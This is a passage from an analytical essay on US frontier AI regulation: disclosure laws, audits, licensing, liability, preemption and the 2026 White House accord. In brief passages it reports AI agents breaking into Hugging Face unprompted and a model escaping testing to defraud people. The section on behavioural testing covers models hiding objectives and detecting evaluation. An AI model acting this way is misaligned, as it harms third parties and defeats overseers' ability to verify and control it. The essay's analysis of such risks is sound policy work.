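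By June 2026 Amodei was writing that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary that shares its title with his essay, reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei also gives a political reason for the earlier restraint. Policymakers had been hard to persuade, and measures such as transparency laws, though inadequate, "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's modest requests in 2025 therefore reflected both uncertainty about the risks and a guess about what could pass.

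Amodei models the new regime on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before manufacturers can sell the planes. In the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the uncensored risk report, question the company, examine its most capable models and publish any disagreement. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

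An agency could act if a developer skipped a required document or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Depending on the option legislators chose, the agency could fine the developer, ban further releases until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

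Anthropic also offers ways to limit this power. One would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, and another would make it go to court for every remedy. Under the first limit, the power to block a release would depend heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Still, OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, asked for less. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it included an outside evaluator who could not block a deployment.

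The June proposal is less clear about what would happen to a developer that breaks its own framework. Anthropic would require developers to follow their frameworks, but the civil penalties it lists are for failing to test, publish or report, and for misrepresenting compliance. A company that openly admitted a breach might avoid a penalty.

In September the requests moved from releases to the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing development because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to providing this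 access unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other developers. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such coordination difficult. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states as well.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that because laws take time, companies should set standards together while legislators work. Legislators would then not have to wait for a practice to mature before requiring it.

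He went further again in his November essay. Stanton reports that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and internal uses of a model as well as commercial releases. He also called for a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. On this point, the company is asking for a law stricter than its current practice, which counts against the suspicion that it only wants legislators to copy what it already does.

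### Whether legislators will tighten a disclosure law

The argument's least certain assumption is that stricter duties will follow disclosure. Anthropic's requests did become stricter within a year because new evidence had made the risks clearer, which fits the argument. But legislators have to agree before a request becomes law, and in June 2026 Anthropic itself described a power to block dangerous releases as going beyond existing law and every proposal then before Congress. The evidence that persuaded the company also came from its own model, so it would have had it without any disclosure law.

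Anthropic's June framework does not guarantee that the rules will tighten later, either. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law covers, and it might update its guidance. Legislators could "begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice, but Anthropic names no date or event that would force them to. Legislators could add one themselves, for example by including duties that take effect automatically when models reach a stated capability, or by giving the law an expiry date so that they have to vote again.

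Without such a provision, the first law may be hard to change. Once a legislature has passed something called an AI safety law, it has less reason to return to the subject, and companies that have paid to comply have a reason to defend the existing rules. The California group similarly warned that early decisions about a technology and its governance can be hard to reverse.

The danger is greater if the first law also stops other legislatures from acting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce his own disclosure bill, objects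 to a federal proposal that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

In the United States, stronger regulation has followed some disclosure laws quickly and others only after decades. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets, but for several years it also barred federal regulators and states from requiring warnings in advertisements. The Food and Drug Administration did not get broad power over tobacco until 2009. In 1986 Congress made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals and left state reporting laws in place. The first national figures came out in 1989, and the next year Congress ordered limits on 189 toxic air pollutants. Congress had other reasons for ordering the limits, and two cases cannot establish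 a rule, but they suggest that a disclosure law is more likely to lead to stronger regulation if it leaves other regulators free to act.

Supporters reply, first, that a stricter law was not available. Wiener's record supports this, since Newsom vetoed his SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but signed his SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Supporters can also point to the conditions they set for a federal law. Anthropic argued in June that Congress should override state laws only if it passed something at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and then only narrowly. Amodei wrote in November, in passages quoted by thezvi, that a federal bill should be mainly a floor and that compliance should not shield a company from liability for harm.

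This reply explains well why disclosure came first, but it is less convincing on why anything stricter should follow, because that depends on how companies respond to a strict bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but does not expect Anthropic to act on it. He notes that the only federal bill the company has promoted is its own October draft, Common Dreams reports. Under that draft, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, a much higher threshold than the one in Amodei's essay.

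The evidence may also never become as clear as the argument requires. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. If they are right, more disclosure could still leave legislators without a firmer basis for setting a threshold.

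The new Congress will be a better test than the essays. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may work with Democrats on safety. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock proposes holding him to that promise by writing the strong federal bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

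## The case for one national standard with few mandates

Opponents of such a bill usually say they want a single national standard, but the phrase covers two positions. Some want safety measures to stay mainly voluntary, with no state regulation. Others accept legal duties for frontier developers but want Congress to set them, so that companies do not face different rules in every state.

### Who holds which position

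Andreessen Horowitz, a main donor to the super PAC Leading the Future, has long argued for regulating harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's affiliate Build American AI, called for a national framework with "the appropriate level of public oversight" (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*), which could mean many requirements or almost none.

The Trump administration has mostly tried to block state AI laws while putting little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce still supported a moratorium that December. At about that time, LawAI argued that a ban now had a realistic chance only if Congress attached some substantive federal policy to it.

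Trump acted without Congress on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' laws stayed in force.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists its main requests: protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these requests covers how developers test for catastrophic risks.

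A second executive order, on 2 June, did address dangerous models. It invited developers to let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the final version imposed no new mandatory rules. In August the largest companies agreed to the terms of the review at the White House. The government kept the terms secret, which annoyed smaller AI labs, according to Nolan (2026). The administration had intervened more directly in June, however, when it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable.

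The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which CFO Dive describes as lobbying for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, welcomed the March framework and asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he signed. Google has also complained in its own name about the patchwork of state laws, and Just Security lists it with OpenAI among the companies that raised the problem with the administration in 2025. Meta has said less, and Fortune (2025) found that, unlike its peers, it had not publicised its proposals to the administration that spring. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg described a set of voluntary promises as a starting point for industry-wide standards. On this thin evidence, Meta is closer to favouring voluntary commitments, while Google's clearest request is for national rules instead of state ones.

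### The arguments for a light national standard

Rules about AI go out of date quickly. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Several laws and bills identified dangerous models by the computing power used in training. Developers then found that further training after the main run could greatly improve a model, and some of the resulting "reasoning" models fell below the thresholds although they were among the most capable in the world. The thresholds can also become too broad, because training gets cheaper every year and a limit meant for the largest companies eventually covers small ones. This is a strong argument against writing technical details into law, but it applies to Congress as much as to the states, and Congress has been slower to pass any AI safety law.

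Differing state laws also cost money. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so if two states define a safety incident differently, it pays lawyers to help it comply with both definitions, which doesn't make the model any safer. In January 2026 a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting framework. These costs are a reason to have one standard but not to have few mandates, because a strict federal law would end the duplication as well as a lenient one.

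Complicated rules hurt small firms most because they have fewer customers to spread compliance costs across. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. They have good reason to worry about broad laws on AI in hiring, lending or health care, which can apply to companies that only use the technology. But the state laws on safety frameworks apply to a handful of developers and don't require filings from a shop that uses a customer-service chatbot.

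The argument about foreign rivals is mainly about China. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in the company's March 2025 proposals to the White House that American states could enforce their laws more easily against domestic companies than Chinese ones. He pointed to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. How much a law would erode that lead depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, but a company could lose its lead if a licence delayed each release by several months.

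Finally, legislators know less about AI than the people who build it. Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to think that governments could regulate the technology while keeping its developers at a distance. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a similar point to Chalfant about officials' lack of knowledge, but concluded that government must regulate urgently and build its own expertise. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, accepted that officials should collect information from companies but objected to letting the companies write the rules. A legislature can get technical advice without adopting the adviser's view of how much risk the public should bear.

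### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) is the source of the best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and assumed that states would keep passing conflicting laws until AI adoption slowed "to a crawl".

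Lower procurement costs account for $39 billion of the total. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption raises adoption by 20%, then multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. That figure is correct only if an extra 20% of all workers take up AI. If 40% already use it, a 20% increase adds 8% of the workforce, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. He also assumes that competition makes contractors pass the full saving on to the government.

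The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. He assumes that the gain builds up gradually and that the Treasury collects 17.3% of it. But Penn Wharton was projecting the effect of AI as a whole. By attributing all of that effect to preemption, Wagener assumes that state laws would otherwise wipe out AI's entire contribution to growth. If they cost the country a tenth of that contribution, which is still a large share, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion.

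Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. His November total was more than double that, mainly because he changed how he added up the gains. In May he counted a flat $120 billion a year in extra output, while in November he let the yearly gain grow until 2035, even though he had switched to a less optimistic forecast of AI's effect on growth. Neither version subtracts anything for harms that state laws might prevent. The estimate is better read as a rough figure for what AI might be worth to the Treasury than as a measure of what state regulation would cost it.

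### Private regulators

Ball offers a more developed alternative. He thinks policing harmful uses is not enough. If criminals used an AI system to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one while the developer had little obligation to prevent the next. He also distrusts a central AI agency. Developers could capture it, and so could professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, which could lobby a single office for rules that protect their work. Congress might also underfund it, as Ball thinks it has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on chips.

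Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators, each with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to sign up with one. Regulators would audit participating developers annually and certify those that met their standards.

In return, a certified developer would gain a safe harbour from tort liability, so it could not be sued for injury or loss when somebody else misused its model. If a thief used the model to rob a company's bank account, the company could sue the thief but not the developer. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since fraud victims cannot sue the phone company for carrying the call. He argues that intelligence has so many possible uses that, without this protection, a developer could face claims over almost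 anything people do, leaving judges and juries to set the safety standard one case at a time.

The developer would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Even with the protection, it would remain liable under statutes such as consumer-protection law and for harm from models it was running itself. Ball's example of such harm is an OpenAI model that escapes from testing and defrauds strangers. Ball wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a certificate would not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over that break-in.

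An obvious weakness is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball would deter this with collective punishment. The commission could revoke the licence of a regulator it found negligent, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its protection. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But if one regulator certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might be afraid to do it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business elsewhere.

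The plan also relies on the threat of the lawsuits that Ball wants to limit. Developers would submit to audits only if they feared being sued over misuse, so few would join the safe harbour if courts rarely held them responsible. Ball allows for a narrower version that covers only harms below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Victims of a catastrophe could then still sue, but developers would have less reason to join.

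California has since adopted something like the first step. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.

### OpenAI's path to "reverse federalism"

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 on the day Newsom signed it, 18 months after asking for nearly the opposite of state regulation. In March 2025 Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies would share what they learned about risks and let agencies test their models. In return they would get intelligence about security threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier models. Lehane noted that only an act of Congress could override those rules, so the voluntary plan still needed legislation.

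That August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the European code of practice. OpenAI had already signed the code and committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. It could therefore have met California's requirements largely through commitments it had already made.

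By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was lobbying state by state for similar laws, a strategy that Lehane called "reverse federalism", according to Gizmodo. States would converge on common rules, which Congress would then adopt nationally. In June the company published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which named the California, New York and Illinois measures as the basis for a federal law. This time OpenAI wanted CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models to be mandatory. But CAISI would not be able to block a release, and Congress would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

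In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed in July what states should copy: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against going much further, and wanted national-security risks and highly technical reviews left to federal experts with access to classified information. This division is sensible for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but less convincing for disclosure, because a state official does not need a security clearance to check whether a company published a report on time.

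In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI urged California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before Congress adjourned in December. He wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory incident reports, all limited to the few laboratories building the most capable models. He also backed SB 813 and three other California bills, on AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had lobbied against some of these four bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

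Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities, and the break-in makes his explanation plausible. But OpenAI had begun to change its position before July, when the old one was already failing. In June a person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption". Once several large states have similar laws, a national version adds little to a company's burden and could stop other states from imposing more requirements. In September Lehane wrote that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", yet he encouraged states to keep legislating only "until Congress acts". OpenAI has accepted national duties, but it has not clearly accepted floor preemption, which would let states keep exceeding them.

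### The White House accord

Trump preferred promises from companies, and on 29 September 2026 he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with his new term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

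The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. A company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and oversees the process. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

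This is more specific about internal oversight than the commitments of 2023, but the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it commits no one to doing so. Brockman signed the accord 20 days after Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane had also proposed industry standards as an immediate step, so OpenAI could sign the accord and keep asking Congress for a law without contradicting itself.

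## The case that disclosure is replacing binding rules

Critics attacked the accord for a weakness they also see in company safety frameworks. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because it let companies define safety themselves and included no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies objected to the wording. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers of checks, so there is no definite commitment for a company to break. They used "will" only in promising to meet regularly about standards.

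A disclosure law is firmer than a voluntary disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law therefore binds the developer to its own plan but not to any particular level of safety. Critics worry that legislators will pass such a law and consider the problem solved.

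### What the critics want instead

Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project does not want companies to write the rules. He told Chalfant that American corporations exist to enrich their shareholders and that nobody should therefore believe their claims to serve the public.

Encode, also called Encode AI, is much friendlier to disclosure. It co-sponsored SB 53 and praised it for turning voluntary commitments into law, but it wants outsiders to check what companies publish. Its vice president, Adam Billen, said that transparency combined with third-party auditing could start a "race to the top" by rewarding careful companies (Encode, 2025). AP reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. The AI Now Institute has less faith in audits, and warned in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that they could entrench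 the largest companies and distract from direct limits on what those companies do.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, wants something close to licensing. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called Trump's June order on voluntary reviews an important step but asked for mandatory reviews and government power to block dangerous releases. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a mixture of auditing and licensing in which a developer could deploy a model only after an independent finding that it met an outside standard.

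Others want development to stop or slow down. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. A statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban only until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes another campaign, Team Human, which seeks an international agreement to slow AI down. Better audits would not address the concerns of people who think that no developer can yet make such systems safe.

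### Four claims about disclosure

The critics' argument combines four claims, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

Under SB 53, each company writes the standard it is judged by. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with the law while saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) adds that the law does not define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test. Companies have reputations to protect, so few would publish anything that blunt, but a weak framework can still look respectable. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI's framework had risk thresholds but no procedure for how breaching them would affect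 the decision to deploy.

*The company can rewrite that standard.* ARI notes that under SB 53, a developer can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. A law could let companies replace outdated tests and still prevent backsliding. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes federal minimum standards whose technical details could change as long as the public's margin of safety never shrank.

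Outsiders cannot verify what companies say. The Future of Life Institute admits that it had to assume official reports were truthful when it graded companies. SB 53 sets up no regular inspections, so ARI expects the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an AI policy institute at Syracuse University, also thought the law put too much of the burden on whistleblowers. He still called it perhaps the best anyone could hope for in an anti-regulatory climate (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*). Making companies publish more would solve only part of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

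*The framework gives legislators a reason to stop at disclosure.* This is the only one of the four claims in which disclosure replaces stricter rules, and it's the hardest to prove. The Stanford article argues that disclosure is politically attractive because it requires companies to spend time and money but doesn't threaten their business, and that it can create "an appearance of regulatory oversight". But the article also says legislators sincerely believe that customers, investors and the public will punish companies once they know the risks.

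Several lawmakers have acted as though disclosure was not enough. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", in a remark quoted by ARI, and a year later he signed SB 813 on independent assessments. In September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois measures urged companies to slow down in a joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). But urging is easier than legislating, and the sponsors of safety bills are the legislators least likely to lose interest. To show that the companies' frameworks led other legislators to settle for disclosure, a critic would need evidence that wavering legislators would have voted for something stricter if the companies had published nothing.

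### One risk under four kinds of rule

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus. It adds classifiers that block 99% of requests for such help in tests, and its managers want to release the model. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At a 99.9% blocking rate, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban suspicious users, but the difference is large enough that it matters who chooses the rate.

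| Type of rule | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The developer | The developer; officials may investigate after a tip or an incident | A penalty for lying or for breaking the framework, but not for having a weak one |
| Audit duty | The developer, or the government if auditors also judge whether the framework is adequate | An independent evaluator or government examiner | A critical report, a penalty or an order to fix the problem |
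| Licensing rule | A government agency | The agency, with evidence from the developer | The developer cannot release the model |
| Liability rule | A court, usually after someone is harmed | The victims' lawyers and expert witnesses | The developer pays damages |

Under a disclosure duty like California's, whether a developer can legally release a model depends on what its own safety framework promises. If the framework calls for "adequate" safeguards and the developer's managers judge 99% effectiveness adequate, it can publish a summary of its assessment and release the model. If the framework promised 99.9%, the same release would break the law. ARI notes that SB 53 does not separately require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it finds. A developer that promised a high standard could therefore face a penalty for a release that would be legal for a competitor with a weaker framework.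 The maximum penalty is also small for companies of this size. The legislature cut it from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly committee.

An auditor could check whether the 99% figure was true. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for outside experts with deep but secure access to confidential information, and it describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a single system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. But a true figure can still be too low, and a compliance audit, which checks whether a company follows its framework, would not reveal that this developer needed 99.9%. ARI distinguishes this from an adequacy audit, which could reveal the shortfall because it checks whether the framework meets a government minimum.

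ARI would let accredited private firms help with compliance audits once enough of them exist, but leave judgements of adequacy to the government. It would also let senior federal officials immediately halt a release or recall a model in extreme cases. These emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

A licensing agency could block a model without finding an emergency, because the developer would need its approval before release. Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* compares this with the approval of new medicines and would make developers prove that a system was suitable for deployment. If the evidence were unclear, the model would stay off the market, whereas under a disclosure duty the developer could release it. But an agency may also refuse or delay useful models, including ones that help biologists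 develop vaccines. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* objects on these grounds that officials at the Food and Drug Administration have been too cautious about promising drugs. Officials are blamed for approving a dangerous product, while few people notice the benefits lost when they refuse a good one. A licence for public release would also not cover a model that a company used internally or that a thief stole before release. The Future of Life Institute would partly address this gap by requiring an audit of the developer's precautions before any large training run.

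Liability works by making companies fear lawsuits. After an attack, a court might ask whether a reasonable developer would have released a model with a 99% blocking rate, and victims' lawyers could demand the company's internal records. SB 1047 would have made companies liable if their models caused serious harm, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue under it, though some suits are still possible. Nautilus reports that a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day Trump announced the accord.

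Under this approach, no agency has to choose a blocking rate in advance, and a company that knows more than any regulator has a reason to use that knowledge. But lawyers may struggle to prove that the attacker needed the model, and no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. If 100,000 people died and courts awarded $10 million for each, damages would total $1 trillion. A developer that expects it would go bankrupt well before that point has little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, unless the law also requires it to carry insurance.

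### What tests can verify

Audits and licences depend on someone being able to test whether a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the usual methods cannot do this for some dangers. In a behavioural test, evaluators give a model questions or tasks and observe what it does. They can show that it has an ability by getting it to use that ability, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during tests produces the same record as a model without one.

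Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with one also always passes, the chance is still 10% after a pass. If the tests would catch it half the time, a pass reduces the chance to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). A pass is therefore least informative for models that can detect when evaluators are testing them, as some models have done in experiments.

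Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine models internally. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the numbers a model computes for signs of deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At that error rate, if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged answers would be honest. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which current laws don't give independent evaluators. The two therefore propose a voluntary pilot in which evaluators would try to reproduce a company's internal tests in a secure computing environment and publish the result whether or not they succeeded. They concede that the full set of tests is not yet practical on the largest models.

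Seth and Sankarapu's criticism of existing laws is weaker than their point about testing. They compared 21 laws, codes and policies but checked only four against the original text, and they wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. More importantly, SB 53 requires companies to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, not to prove that their models have no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a risk report would be meaningful only if a company could prove claims like that. This is a fair criticism of how much confidence people place in the reports, but it doesn't show that the law requires companies to do something impossible.

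They also accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims. Help with a biological weapon falls somewhere in between. Evaluators can show that a model gives dangerous help and measure how often a classifier stops it. But they can't be certain that a model that failed to help them would also fail to help someone more skilled, or that it wasn't hiding its abilities. Developers can partly address this problem with safeguards that work whatever the model's intentions, such as restricting who can use it.

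Inconclusive tests are as much a problem for an auditor or a licensing agency as for a company writing its own system card. Stricter rules would not remove the uncertainty, but they could change who makes the final decision on a release in those cases.

### Disclosure as evidence for later enforcement

Defenders of disclosure laws reply, as Anthropic argued in 2025, that disclosure supplies the evidence for stricter rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the same case for SB 53.

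In the biology example, a published framework would give the attorney general a written promise to compare with what the company did. Victims' lawyers could use it to show that the company knew about the danger, and a competitor's framework might show that better safeguards were affordable. A regulator choosing between 99% and 99.9% would want to know what several companies had already achieved. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked governments and the public to hold companies "to their own words", which is possible only if the companies have published commitments.

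The Stanford article argues that disclosure probably achieves little without enforcement, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels did not end obesity. These are weak examples, because a measure can reduce a harm without eliminating it. A better objection is that companies choose what to disclose and may leave out what a regulator needs. The Institute for Security and Technology found a related problem in OpenAI's June blueprint, which lists evaluations, comparable reports and audits as duties but does not set out the earlier steps they depend on.

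ARI's plan uses disclosure much as defenders of disclosure describe, but includes the later steps in the same law. Developers would first file their frameworks. A regulator would then use those documents, government tests and independent research to set minimum standards, and would raise the standards as safety methods improved. States could still set stricter rules, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

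Under this plan, a company that demonstrated a better safeguard could prompt the regulator to require it of everyone. A company might therefore not reveal a safeguard it doesn't want to be forced to keep, and a rich company might advertise one that its competitors can't afford.

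## The case that safety rules protect the largest companies

A developer that advertises an expensive safeguard may be careful, or it may hope that regulators will require the safeguard from competitors that can't afford it. Some opponents of AI safety laws think the second motive explains most of what frontier developers ask for.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that safety rules would protect the largest companies. He used the economist Bruce Yandle's story about bans on alcohol, in which Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared some researchers worried about AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel to the bootleggers.

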